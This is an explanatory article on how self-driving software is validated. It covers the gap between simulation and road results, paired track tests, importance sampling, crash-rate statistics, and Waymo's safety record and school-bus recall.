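Hardware-in-the-loop testing connects the car's actual computer, Thor, to a simulator. The simulator renders the street and converts the images into the electrical signals that real cameras would send. Thor runs the production software and sends steering and braking commands, which the simulator uses to move the virtual car. 凤凰网 lists such tests as part of Halos SAFE, Nvidia's new safety assessment framework.

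In an ordinary data-centre test, the simulator can wait for a slow plan, so a model that usually takes 90 milliseconds but needs 160 for one plan in a hundred scores the same as one that is always on time. On the computer used in the car, that model misses its deadline about once every ten seconds. The delay may come from another program competing for memory or from a chip that slows down as it heats up, and neither happens in the same way on a data-centre server.

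The rig can also reveal errors from converting the model to 4-bit numbers, if the data-centre test used the original model. Another problem it typically reveals is faulty timestamps, which make a moving car appear in two places.

Most usefully, developers can cause faults on purpose without putting anyone at risk. They can cut the power to one Thor while the virtual car is in the middle lane at 30 metres per second, measure how long the other takes to respond, and see whether the car reaches the hard shoulder. They can then repeat the test with a frozen camera image or a blocked network.

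These tests can't run faster than real time, so one pass through AlpaSim's 913 scenes takes more than five hours on a single rig. Fourteen cameras at 30 images a second need 420 images a second, and NuRec's stated rate is 100. The rig would therefore need at least five graphics processors, each delivering its images on time. Other software has to supply the radar signals, which must match the courier's position in the images.

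NuRec's output also differs from a real camera's because NuRec renders finished colour images, whereas a real camera sends raw sensor values. Developers can either convert the images back into approximate raw data or feed them in after Thor's image-processing circuit, which leaves that circuit untested.

A laboratory bench rig doesn't reproduce the heat and vibration of a car. The bench version of Nvidia's developer kit works between 0 and 35 degrees Celsius, and the in-vehicle version works up to 45. To test whether the computer starts after a car has been parked in hot sun for an afternoon, a developer needs the production board and a climate chamber.

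## How closely simulated results match results on the road

A pass in AlpaSim or on a hardware rig is useful only if the same software would also pass on a real street. The difference between a system's behaviour in simulation and on the road is called the sim-to-real gap, and it can mislead a developer in two ways. If a simulated courier is easier to see than a real one, the car may pass in simulation and then hit someone on the road. If a rendering fault makes the car brake unnecessarily, the developer may spend a week on a problem that doesn't occur on the road. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl et al., 2026), a review of 235 studies, calls the first error false confidence and the second a false alarm.

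### Images, perception, movement and outcome

Comparing a simulated drive past the double-parked van with a real one involves four questions:

- Does the rendered image look like what the camera would have recorded?
- Does the driving software respond to it as it would to the real image?
- Do the car and the other road users move as they would on the street?
- Does the drive end the same way, with a collision or without one?

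A simulation that matches the road on one measure may not match it on the next. An image can have an excellent PSNR and still omit a courier. The software can detect her at the right moment while the simulated brakes respond too quickly. The car's path can be accurate to 20 centimetres in a scene where 10 centimetres separate a near miss from a collision. A matching outcome also doesn't show that everything before it was right, since a simulated car may stop in time only because an image fault made it brake early.

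Researchers have studied sensor data and perception far more than safety outcomes. Lambertenghi and colleagues count 107 studies that compare sensor data or perception, 96 that compare driving behaviour, 37 that compare vehicle dynamics and 34 that report safety outcomes such as collisions. Only three studies report all four kinds of measure, and even those don't necessarily trace how an error in the image changes the car's behaviour and then the safety outcome.

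### Driving the same test on a track and in simulation

The most direct check is a paired test. The developer stages the van scene on a closed track, with dummies on moving platforms in place of the courier and the cyclist. The car drives through it and logs its sensor data, detections and path. The developer then rebuilds the scene in simulation and runs the same software from the same starting position and speed. The two runs are compared on when the software detected the courier dummy, where the car was at each moment, and whether the car touched the dummy.

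Developers should rebuild the scene from one recorded pass and compare the simulated drive with a separate one. If they use the same recording for both, the optimiser has already fitted the scene to that drive, so the agreement looks better than it would on a new drive.

Real drives also differ from one another. Suppose the car makes five runs on the track and stops 1.6, 1.9, 2.0, 2.2 and 2.8 metres from the dummy. The standard deviation is 0.45 metres, so two real runs typically differ by √2 × 0.45, or about 0.63 metres. Even a perfect simulator with the same randomness would typically differ from a single real run by that much. Averaging the five runs reduces the uncertainty to about 0.2 metres, which is small enough to detect a simulator error of 0.5 metres but not one of 0.1 metres.

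Pass-or-fail results have a similar limit. If the real car hits the dummy in 20% of runs, two real runs have the same result only 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), and a perfect simulator would match a real run no more often. A simulator in which the car never hits anything would match the real result 80% of the time, so judging simulators only by how often they match would favour the worse one.

For this reason, Lambertenghi and colleagues want researchers to publish the full table of passes and failures. Here is an invented example with 1,000 paired tests.

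| | Passes in simulation | Fails in simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Passes on the track | 985 | 5 |
| Fails on the track | 8 | 2 |

The car passed in simulation in eight of the ten tests that it failed on the track, and five of the seven simulated failures did not occur on the track. The simulated and track results still agree in 98.7% of the tests because the car rarely failed in either setting. The failure rates are also similar, at 7 per thousand tests in simulation and 10 per thousand on the track, even though most of the failures occurred in different tests.

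### Perception on rendered images

Testing perception alone takes less work because nobody has to drive the car again. The developer runs a detector on recorded and rendered images and compares the results, as Nvidia did in *Instant NuRec*. According to a guide Nvidia produced with Li Auto, the carmaker repeats this comparison for every new version of its reconstruction software, checking lane markings, 3D objects and the space they occupy. The guide gives no scores. Academic teams have run detectors on other neural renderings, as in *Are NeRFs ready for autonomous driving?*, but there appears to be no independent published test of NuRec.

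An average can also hide differences between real and simulated results. Suppose a detector misses 5 of 100 pedestrians in the real images and a different 5 of the same 100 in the rendered ones. Recall is 95% in both cases, but the results differ for ten pedestrians. The developer therefore has to match detections pedestrian by pedestrian. If an end-to-end model doesn't output detections, the developer can compare the trajectories it plans from the real and rendered images of the same moment.

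Rendered data can improve training and still be unreliable for testing. *Industrial-Grade Sensor Simulation via Gaussian Splatting* (Zeng, Du and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Alibaba's logistics company Cainiao, reports that adding rendered data to real training data made detectors more accurate on real recordings. This shows that the renderings contain useful information. But images that help a detector learn what lorries look like can still make it miss a particular lorry when they are used in a test.

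### A full-size car on a street in Munich

*Cam2Sim* (Jannussi, Lambertenghi and colleagues, 2026) tested the same driving software on a real street and in a Gaussian reconstruction of it. The real car, a converted Volkswagen Passat, drove along 450 metres of a residential street with three bends and parked cars. DAVE-2, an early end-to-end network from Nvidia, steered using the front camera's images, while a simple controller held the speed at 20 kilometres an hour.

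The researchers, from universities in Turin and Munich, then rebuilt the street in CARLA. They tested the network on CARLA's ordinary computer graphics and on images rendered from Gaussians, which they fitted with open-source tools, not NuRec.

| | Real street | Gaussian images | CARLA's own graphics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed runs | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Share of the route completed | 100% | 100% | 20–23% |
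| PSNR against the recording | – | 16.7 dB | 11.2 dB |
| Average steering jitter | 1.17 rad/s | 0.87 rad/s | – |

A developer who tested only with CARLA's graphics would have rejected a network that can drive this street. The Gaussian images led to the right result despite their poor quality. Their PSNR of 16.7 decibels means a typical brightness error of 15%, compared with about 2% for NuRec on Nvidia's own recordings. DAVE-2 probably needed little more than the edges of the road and the parked cars.

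The simulated and real cars' paths matched less closely than their results. With Gaussian images, 67% of the simulated car's positions were outside the driving corridor, by half a metre on average, whereas the real car never left it. The simulated steering was also about a quarter smoother. These differences did no harm on an empty street, but being half a metre off would matter when passing a courier.

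Since the real car never failed, the experiment can't show whether Gaussian images hide failures. A simulator in which every car passes would also have produced 0 failures in 3 runs. Three runs without a failure are weak evidence about the real car too, because a car that fails 63% of its runs would still have about a 5% chance of completing all three. The reconstruction contained no moving road users, so the comparison doesn't cover reactions to other traffic.

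### Separating image errors from motion errors

When a simulated path is wrong, the developer needs to know whether the images or the vehicle model caused it. Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, separated the two with a small model car on indoor tracks. In hundreds of tests at TU Munich, they compared four arrangements:

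| Arrangement | What the software receives | What moves |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | simulated sensor data | simulated car |
| Vehicle-in-the-loop | simulated sensor data | real car |
| Mixed reality | real sensor data with simulated obstacles inserted | real car |
| Real test | real sensor data | real car |

Errors in perception changed the driving more than errors in the car's motion did. Only mixed reality reproduced the failures seen in the real tests. Full simulation also showed less variation between runs than the real tests did, because the simulated car moved too perfectly.

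However, the simulator used ordinary game graphics, so its images were an obvious weak point. With realistic images rendered from Gaussians, errors in simulated motion could account for more of the remaining gap. The relative importance of image and motion errors also depends on the vehicle. *R-CARLA* (2025), a simulator for autonomous racing, reduced its gap between simulation and reality by 42% with a better vehicle model, and by 81% with a more accurate track map and sensor simulation. The two percentages may describe different measurements, so they don't show which correction matters more.

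Li Auto thinks the vehicle model's level of detail is rarely the main limit when testing driving software. It wants a predictable controller, so that a change in the result comes from the driving model, and allows errors of up to 20 centimetres sideways and 50 centimetres lengthwise. These tolerances are reasonable for comparing two versions of a model, but too loose for a scene in which the car stops 40 centimetres from a courier.

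Waabi, a Canadian self-driving truck company and one of Uber's robotaxi partners, uses mixed reality to test full-size trucks. Waabi's *Mixed reality testing pushes the boundaries of AV safety* describes how the company alters a truck's camera and lidar data while the truck drives on a test track, so that its software reacts to pedestrians and cars that aren't there. Using the truck's real brakes, tyres and computer removes several sources of error, but the inserted pedestrians and cars are still simulated.

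### Waabi's 99.7% realism score

Waabi has also published the best-known figure for simulator accuracy. In March 2025, its chief executive, Urtasun (2025), in *Simulator realism*, reported a score of 99.7% from paired tests of Waabi's own truck and simulator. The formula is

realism score = (1 − average relative distance) × 100,

where the distance is between the real and the simulated path of the truck. She argues that similar overall statistics aren't enough. A truck might brake hard equally often in both worlds, but for imaginary pedestrians in simulation and for scraps of tyre on the real motorway. The totals would match although the simulator had reproduced none of the real faults. This is a good argument for paired tests, whoever runs them.

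The score itself is less informative. In Transport Topics' *Waabi Says Virtual Robotrucks Give Real-World Results*, Urtasun says it means predicting positions to within 10 centimetres after a truck has advanced 30 metres. If the permitted error grows in proportion to distance, it reaches 2 metres after 600 metres, or 20 seconds at 30 metres per second.

A simulation can score highly and still produce the wrong outcome. Suppose a real truck travels 100 metres and stops 1 metre short of a pedestrian, while the simulated truck stops half a metre past the pedestrian's position. The paths differ by at most 1.5 metres in 100, so the score would be around 98.5% or higher, even though only the simulated truck hits the pedestrian.

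Urtasun's post shows five motorway examples with lane changes, an exit ramp and merging traffic, which scored from 99.0 to 99.8%. None is an emergency stop. The post doesn't give the number of tests or a table of passes and failures, and nobody outside Waabi appears to have repeated the measurement. Still, Waabi has published a definition and an absolute error, which is more than most of its competitors have done.

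### Nvidia's paired drives

*Sim2Val* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a paper on statistics, is the closest thing to a paired test from Nvidia. It compares 138 real drives through intersections and 75 on curvy roads with runs of the same driving policy in reconstructions of those scenes, made in an unnamed internal Nvidia simulator. Each drive was measured by its closest distance to another vehicle and its average distance from the centre of the lane. The correlation between real and simulated values was above 0.9 for both measures.

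The purpose was to learn more from a small number of real drives. Let F be the real value and G the simulated one. The researchers estimate the real average as

average F − β × (average G in the paired drives − average G in extra simulated drives),

where β depends on how closely F follows G. If the 138 real intersections happened to be emptier than usual, the simulated distances there will be larger than in the 781 extra simulated drives, and the formula lowers the real average to compensate. In this case it lowered the average from 10.56 to 9.59 metres and reduced the variance of the estimate by 82.9%. Reaching the same certainty without simulation would have taken 807 real drives instead of 138.

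A correlation this high is easier to reach than it sounds, because a nearly empty junction has large distances in both worlds and a crowded one has small distances in both. The published variance implies that the closest distance had a standard deviation of about 12 metres across the real drives. For this measure the correlation was 0.995, which still leaves a typical error of

12 × √(1 − 0.995²) ≈ 1.2 metres

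for a single drive, even after the best linear correction. That is accurate enough for estimating an average, but not for judging whether the car cleared the courier's elbow.

Correlation also doesn't detect consistent errors. If every simulated distance were twice the real one, the correlation and the reduction in variance would be the same as if the distances matched. The results table doesn't give the average simulated distances, so readers can't check for this kind of error. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their method covers average performance and not rare, severe events. The driving experiment also doesn't compare collisions.

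In the same paper, simulation was almost useless for predicting a four-legged robot's errors in walking speed. The correlation between real and simulated errors was only 0.07, though a correction learned from 50 real tests raised it to 0.62. A company therefore has to measure the correlation for its own vehicle and simulator before relying on the method.

Nvidia now advertises that AlpaSim reduces the variance of real-world metrics by up to 83%. The figure matches the one in *Sim2Val*, which doesn't mention AlpaSim. If the figure comes from that paper, Nvidia is applying a result about distances in an internal simulator to a public product. Nvidia also calls this better accuracy, but lower variance only makes the estimate of the real average more certain. It doesn't mean the simulator matches the road more closely.

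Nvidia has not published data on how often the same software passed or failed the same scenes on the road and in simulation with NuRec and AlpaSim. *DriveEnv-NeRF* (Shen, Hsu and colleagues, 2024), whose team included an Nvidia researcher, had already aimed to forecast a driving agent's real performance from a reconstructed scene. Nvidia also has ample simulation capacity, since its guide reports 4 million clip evaluations a day and 200,000 safety-critical assessments a week. A few hundred of these with matching track runs would be more informative to a buyer than the millions without them.

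Li Auto's routine checks come closer to a paired test. After each change to its reconstruction software, it has the driving software drive recorded scenes again in simulation and compares the new path with the recorded one. Each simulated drive starts with what the software had in memory at that point in the real drive. Li Auto groups the scenes by event, such as cut-ins above 80 kilometres an hour, and measures how consistently each kind of event recurs in simulation. When choosing a release, it gives this consistency more weight than PSNR.

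The guide doesn't include any of these rates or specify whether they account for false alarms. If they count only recorded events that recur in simulation, a simulated car that brakes at everything would reproduce every recorded emergency stop.

Nvidia could run an open test at Mcity, the University of Michigan's 32-acre test track. Mcity has a public digital twin that includes its road surfaces and signs, along with software that adds traffic. In 2025, Nvidia named Mcity as one of the organisations building on its simulation tools. According to *Generative AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025), engineers can run the same scenarios in the twin and on the track, and the track costs the university's own faculty about $2,400 a day. Neither source reports how closely results from the twin and the track agree. Even at several times the faculty price, a week of paired tests would cost Nvidia very little.

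### The right ranking with the wrong failure rates

Suppose a developer knows the real and simulated failure rates of three versions of its software.

| Version | Real failures per 1,000 drives | Simulated failures per 1,000 drives |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 6 |
| C | 4 | 12 |

The simulator ranks the versions correctly, with a correlation of 1, but it overstates the risk threefold. The overstatement doesn't affect a developer's choice between A and B, but it matters a great deal to a city that wants to know how often the cars will fail. A simulator could also understate the risk fourfold and still correlate perfectly, with simulated rates of 0.25, 0.5 and 1 against real rates of 1, 2 and 4.

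Dividing by three corrects the table but may not work for the next version. Suppose the developer trains version C further inside the simulator, and it learns to cope with rendering faults that never occur on a real street. Its simulated rate falls from 12 to 4, so the developer expects 1.3 real failures per thousand. The real rate is still 4. A correction factor is safest when the new version resembles the ones used to calculate it, and training in the test simulator is a good way to break that resemblance. (Three versions in the right order are also weak evidence, since a random order would be right one time in six.)

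Many studies of how well simulation ranks driving systems include no road tests. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports that a fast test correlates strongly with closed-loop scores in the nuPlan simulator, while open-loop error, the distance between planned and recorded paths, has almost no correlation with them. This is a good reason to prefer the fast test to open-loop error, but it doesn't show how well the fast test predicts results on the road.

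Simulators can also give conflicting results, as AlpaSim and HUGSIM did when Gao and colleagues compared Lao Siji with WA-JEPA. The two simulators use different scenes and scores, so each result may be correct for its own simulator, but a buyer can't tell from them which model would drive better in Munich. The AlpaSim challenge's capability score doesn't show this either, because the organisers calculate it entirely from simulated drives.

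### Crashes, glare, rain and rare objects

A path error of 20 centimetres makes no difference when the car passes two metres from everyone, but it can decide the outcome when the car is close to a collision. At 10 metres per second, the car covers 20 centimetres in 20 milliseconds, so a small mistake in brake timing is enough to produce an error that size. A simulator can therefore match the road on thousands of easy drives and still be unreliable on the few that come close to a collision. Developers need to run such near-collisions both in simulation and in the real world, where they have to use dummies instead of people. A dummy doesn't look or move quite like a courier with a box, so even these tests leave some doubt about perception.

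Glare is a problem for a different reason: much of it arises inside the lens, and it shifts when the camera turns relative to the sun. A reconstruction that stores colours at points in the street would probably show glare as a pale haze in a fixed place, or average it away. If the simulated car then takes another path, the glare will be wrong at the moments when it might hide the courier from a real camera.

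Heavy rain has similar effects. Drops on the lens move with the car and not with the street, lorries throw up spray, and lidar pulses reflect off the water. Cosmos can make a dry street look wet, but realistic-looking rain isn't evidence that a detector will fail where it would in real rain. Testing that requires real water, and only three of the 235 studies in the review by Lambertenghi and colleagues used a chamber that produces artificial rain, fog or spray.

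Rare objects are difficult because the driving model's predictions about them are less certain. A detector trained on many cars can still easily recognise a slightly blurred one. It may have been trained on very few scraps of tyre, so a small change in texture could decide whether the car brakes or drives over one. Good agreement on common objects is therefore weak evidence of agreement on rare ones, and a test set with only one or two scraps of tyre is too small to measure it.

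### Repeating the comparison after a change

Any measured agreement applies only to the combination of car, driving software and simulator that was tested. If a carmaker fits sharper cameras, the driving model may start to use fine detail that older recordings don't contain and the renderer can't reproduce. Retraining can have the same effect, because the new model may rely on parts of the image that the old one didn't use. Lambertenghi and colleagues point out that an update to the simulator can improve agreement in some conditions and worsen it in others.

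How much testing the developer has to repeat depends on what has changed. If only the renderer is new, the developer can keep the old track results and rerun the simulated half of each pair. NuRec had new versions in August, September and October 2026, so this check needs to be automatic. If the driving model is new, the old track results apply only to the previous model, and the developer has to repeat the track tests. Few developers will repeat every test for every software update. A small, fixed set of track scenes would be more practical, if it includes some that the car only just passes and the developer never uses the scenes for training.

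## How much evidence a claim about crash rates needs

Paired tests can show that a simulated drive past the double-parked van ends the same way a real one would. The claim that robotaxis kill fewer people than human drivers do is harder to support because it is about a rate, and fatal crashes are so rare that even a large fleet can go years without one.

### Three divided by the miles driven

Suppose a fleet has driven n miles without a death. If its true rate is r deaths per mile, the chance of getting through one mile without a death is 1 − r, and the chance of getting through all n miles is

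(1 − r)ⁿ ≈ e^(−rn).

The chance of a record with no crashes falls to 5% when rn equals the natural logarithm of 20, which is 2.996. If the true rate were above about 3/n, a crash-free record would have had less than a 5% chance. Statisticians call 3/n the 95% upper limit on the rate, and they call this shortcut the rule of three.

In 2025, 1.10 people died on American roads per 100 million miles driven, according to *Trump’s Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025*, from the federal road-safety regulator, NHTSA. To show a lower rate, a fleet would need to drive 273 million miles without a death. This requirement rises as human driving gets safer. It would have been 250 million miles at a rate of 1.2, roughly the rate a year earlier, and would be 303 million at 0.99, the estimate for the first quarter of 2026 in NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts Crash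 Stats* (2026).

A thousand robotaxis each driving 50,000 miles a year would take five years to cover 250 million miles and about five and a half to cover 273 million. One death during that driving raises the requirement from 273 million miles to about 430 million, and a second raises it to about 570 million.

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock at the American research institute RAND, concluded that test driving alone can't provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries, because the fleets of the time would have needed tens and sometimes hundreds of years to drive enough miles. Measuring a rate takes far longer than showing that it lies below a limit. Estimating a death rate to within 20% requires about 96 deaths, which would take 8.7 billion miles at the rate for human drivers.

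A safe fleet can also fail the test through bad luck. A fleet with half the human death rate would average 1.5 deaths in 273 million miles, and its chance of having none is only 22%. Even a fleet with a tenth of the human rate has a 26% chance of at least one death.

The calculation also assumes a constant crash rate, but developers change their software every few weeks. Restarting the count at zero miles for each new driving model would be strictly correct but too severe for most updates, because the old miles are still evidence about the brakes, the sensors and any unchanged code. No formula determines how many of the old miles should count. To count them, a developer has to argue that the new version is no worse in any situation that matters, and simulation is the only practical way to check many situations before release.

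### Exposure times crash probability

Simulation can also help to estimate the rate itself, if the developer splits it into two factors:

crash rate = sum over situations of exposure × probability of a crash in that situation.

Exposure is the number of times the car meets a situation per million miles. Recordings from a real fleet provide the exposure, and simulation provides the crash probability. Here is an invented example with three situations.

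| Situation | Times per million miles | Crash probability in simulation | Crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone steps out from in front of a stopped vehicle | 50 | 0.2% | 0.1 |
| Another car cuts in closely | 1,000 | 0.01% | 0.1 |
| Another car runs a red light | 10 | 3% | 0.3 |
| Total | | | 0.5 |

The rarest situation causes more than half of the crashes. If the operator moves the fleet to a district with three times as many double-parked vans, the first row rises to 0.3 and the total to 0.7, even though the software hasn't changed. A pass rate over generated variants doesn't account for how often the fleet meets each situation, so it isn't a crash rate.

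Exposure can be measured in fairly few miles. An event that happens ten times per million miles happens about 100 times in 10 million, which is enough to estimate its frequency to within 20%. Human-driven cars can collect these miles, so a developer can start before it has any driverless cars. However, exposure depends partly on how the car drives. A robotaxi that leaves long gaps will probably encounter more cut-ins than the human drivers in the developer's recordings.

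The second factor includes every simulator error. If the images make cars that run red lights a little too easy to see, and the true crash probability is 6% rather than the simulated 3%, the total should be 0.8 instead of 0.5. To estimate deaths, the developer needs a third factor, the probability that a crash kills someone, which depends heavily on impact speed.

### Importance sampling

Some crashes are so rare that estimating their probability takes too long even in simulation. Suppose that in one of every 10,000 drives past a parked van, a courier steps out with less than a second to spare. The car hits the courier in 20% of those cases and never otherwise, so the true probability of a crash is 0.0001 × 0.2, or 1 in 50,000. About two of every 100,000 ordinary simulated drives would end in a crash, but any given 100,000 could produce none or five.

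Importance sampling makes the dangerous cases more common in the test and then corrects for this in the arithmetic. If p(x) is the probability of a drive x on the real street and q(x) its probability in the test, the estimate from N drives is

(1/N) × sum over the drives that crashed of p(x) / q(x).

In this example, the tester makes the courier step out late in half of the drives. Of 1,000 drives, 500 have a late courier and about 100 end in a crash. Each crash gets a weight of 0.0001 / 0.5, or 0.0002, so the estimate is 100 × 0.0002 / 1,000, which is again 1 in 50,000. The estimate's typical error is just under 10%. Ordinary sampling would need about 5.6 million drives for the same precision.

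The method reduces the number of simulated drives, but the tester still has to know p. If couriers really step out late once in 5,000 drives, the true crash probability is twice the estimate, and running more simulations won't correct the error. If the simulated street has no couriers who step out, hesitate and turn back, the estimate also leaves out crashes with them.

Traffic makes the choice of q much harder. Ten cars that each make ten decisions a second for 20 seconds make 2,000 decisions, and the weight of a drive is the product of 2,000 ratios. If each ratio is 1.01, the product is over 400 million, so one unusual drive can dominate the estimate. A better approach changes behaviour only at the few moments when it matters.

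In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues trained the surrounding vehicles to make a dangerous manoeuvre when it would test the automated car most. Ordinary reinforcement learning struggles with this because nearly every moment in traffic is uneventful and gives the network nothing to learn from. The researchers removed these moments from the training data and joined up the critical ones. They kept track of the importance weights, so they could still calculate the crash rate in normal traffic. They tested a real automated car on a motorway track and an urban track, with simulated vehicles around it, and reported that the method was 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than testing in normal traffic.

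At the top of that range, 273 million miles shrink to about 2,700. But the test measures the crash rate in a particular model of traffic, so that model has to be realistic, including in its near misses. *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism* (Yan, Zou and colleagues, 2023) describes simulated traffic trained to reproduce real rates of crashes and near misses. In *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* (2024), Liu and Feng argue that the shortage of critical events in driving data hinders the training of driving software as well as its testing.

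### An event that nobody simulated

A simulator's library might have no scene in which a ladder slides off a van. If this happens in front of a car once per million miles on real roads, and 1% of these incidents cause a fatal crash, a fleet driving 100 million miles would encounter 100 falling ladders and one person would die. Ladders alone would then cause almost as many deaths per mile as all human driving does.

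If the simulated scenes gave a rate of 0.3 deaths per 100 million miles, the true rate would be 1.3, which is worse than the human rate instead of far better. A billion more simulated miles would only narrow the margin of error around 0.3. Generated variants of those scenes are unlikely to contain the ladder either.

In real driving, a fleet will probably encounter a ladder long before a ladder causes a death. By the rule of three, it has a 95% chance of encountering at least one ladder in 3 million miles. But 99 of 100 encounters end without a fatal crash, so the developer has to look for unusual events as well as crashes.

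A fleet can gather evidence about one common kind of event more easily than about many rare kinds, even if the rare kinds are just as frequent in total. Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of rare event, each of which happens once per billion miles. Together they happen about once per million miles. After 271 million miles, the distance Waymo's cars had driven without a human driver by June 2026, a fleet would have encountered only about 240 of the 1,000 kinds.

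The Good–Turing method estimates how often a fleet will meet new kinds of event by dividing the number of kinds it has seen exactly once by the miles it has driven. In this example, the fleet would have seen about 207 kinds exactly once in 271 million miles, which gives the correct rate of 0.76 new kinds per million miles. In practice, the estimate depends on how people sort events into kinds, such as whether they count a ladder and a mattress as the same kind. It also doesn't measure how many of the new events would be fatal.

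### Waymo's 271 million miles

Waymo has by far the best public record for checking such estimates. It reports the crashes and driverless miles of its robotaxis in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The table gives crashes per million miles through June 2026.

| Outcome | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
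| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |

Waymo had about 3 crashes with a serious injury or death over this distance, while human drivers would have had about 58. Because of chance, a count of 3 could come from a true average anywhere from 1 to 9, so the true reduction is probably between 85% and 99%. Waymo had 7 crashes that injured pedestrians, compared with an expected 93 for human drivers.

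The total distance is almost exactly the 273 million miles required under the rule of three, but it doesn't support a conclusion about deaths. The rule applies only to a record with no deaths, and Waymo groups deaths with serious injuries. Waymo writes that it hasn't driven enough miles to test the rate of fatal crashes separately.

Waymo's researchers reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and replaced one of the drivers with Waymo's software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is good evidence that a robotaxi won't repeat the mistakes of drunk or distracted people. The simulation can't test for mistakes that only software makes, because those mistakes don't occur in crashes between human drivers.

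### How fair is the human baseline?

The human baseline comes from police reports and mileage counts in the counties where Waymo operates. Waymo excludes freeways and gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. It also assumes that 32% of human injury crashes are not reported to the police. Without that correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles, and Waymo's rate would still be 74% lower, instead of 82%.

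Another possible mistake is to compare different units. Police recorded 5.9 million crashes in the United States in 2022, involving 10.5 million vehicles. An operator counts a crash whenever one of its own cars is involved, so its rate should be compared with the number of vehicles in crashes per mile. A fleet that drove as well as the average driver would look 1.8 times as dangerous as it is if its rate were compared with crashes per mile. Waymo counts vehicles for both its own rate and the human one.

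Location matters even more. Waymo's human baseline for injury crashes is 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco and 2.49 in Los Angeles. A robotaxi with 3 injury crashes per million miles would have less than half the human rate in San Francisco but a higher rate than humans in Los Angeles.

An independent study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that American insurers fund, is broadly consistent with Waymo's findings. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. The researchers counted only crashes that a person would typically report to the police. They found that the driverless cars' crash rate was 68% lower than that of human drivers, and their injury-crash rate was 81% lower.

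The two comparisons agree less on individual cities. IIHS found the smallest clear advantage in San Francisco, at 35%, while Waymo reports its largest reduction in injury crashes there, at 90%. In Austin, IIHS found that Waymo's crash rate was 4% above the human rate, though from few crashes. The comparisons cover different years and kinds of crash, and Waymo gives busy districts extra weight, which may also raise its San Francisco baseline. Until someone reconciles the city results, the overall reduction deserves more confidence than the figure for any one city.

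A common objection to comparing self-driving cars with the average driver is that the average includes people who are drunk, tired or driving old cars. The age of the cars explains little of Waymo's advantage. Waymo cites a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, in which its cars had 92% fewer injury claims than all human-driven vehicles and 90% fewer than recent models. Nobody has good figures for the miles that sober, attentive people drive, so a comparison with them isn't possible yet.

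Another objection is that an empty car has nobody inside to injure. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carry no passenger. Waymo answers that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and that airbag crashes have fallen as much as injury crashes. This reply is convincing for the overall result, but not for the exact size of the reduction in injuries.

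Other gaps are harder to close. Waymo doesn't adjust the baseline for the time of day, and its figures include no appreciable snow. It also pools all its software releases, so a fault in the newest one would hardly change an average over 271 million miles. A buyer can learn from the record how Waymo's cars have performed so far, but much less about the newest release. The method comes from a peer-reviewed paper by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, which covered 56.7 million miles, but peer review can't make up for data that hasn't been collected.

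### A software update and the school buses

In the autumn of 2025, Waymo's cars began to drive past stopped school buses with flashing red lights, which is illegal because children may be crossing. According to Waymo's recall filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the fault first appeared in the software released on 20 August.

Waymo's software already had a feature that kept the car from blocking priority vehicles, including buses. The August release changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. With the new predictions, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus and drove on to clear the way. Each part may have looked reasonable alone, and this fault couldn't have appeared in Waymo's earlier miles because the software didn't yet combine the two.

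Waymo runs many simulations and says its software has hundreds of human lifetimes of driving experience on the road and in simulation. The filing doesn't explain why tests before the release missed the fault. School buses are a known hazard, so the gap was probably in how the simulated encounters unfolded or in what the tests counted as a failure. For example, a test that counts only collisions as failures would have passed these drives.

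The first known case occurred on 22 September, soon after most of the fleet had received the release, and Waymo found it by monitoring its cars. Police issued 12 citations between 25 September and 14 November. Assuming the fleet drove 2 million miles a week, that is one citation per 1.2 million miles, about as rare as the ladders. Driving on the road revealed the fault within weeks, without a crash.

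Repairing it took longer. According to the filing, Waymo had installed new software in all 3,067 affected cars by 17 November, after validating it successfully. But the Austin school district reported five more incidents that month after the update, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). A year later the regulator opened a review of whether the update had worked. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents under review happened after Waymo said the repair was complete. Waymo replied that it hasn't received a school-bus citation since March, as reported in St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026).

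A simulation of the driving software alone would miss the cause of one of the later incidents. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo in Austin stopped correctly for a school bus and sent a query to a remote employee in Michigan about whether the bus's signals were active. The employee answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out, according to federal accident investigators' preliminary report (NTSB, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers*, 2026). Five vehicles with human drivers also passed the same bus, so a comparison with people might still favour Waymo. But a developer testing its cars would also have to simulate the remote staff, including their mistakes.

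### Recalls without a crash

Waymo had a similar problem on freeways in 2026. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), filed in July, describes cars that could enter freeway construction zones and drive through them at speed. The software may have given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or it may have failed to recognise the zone.

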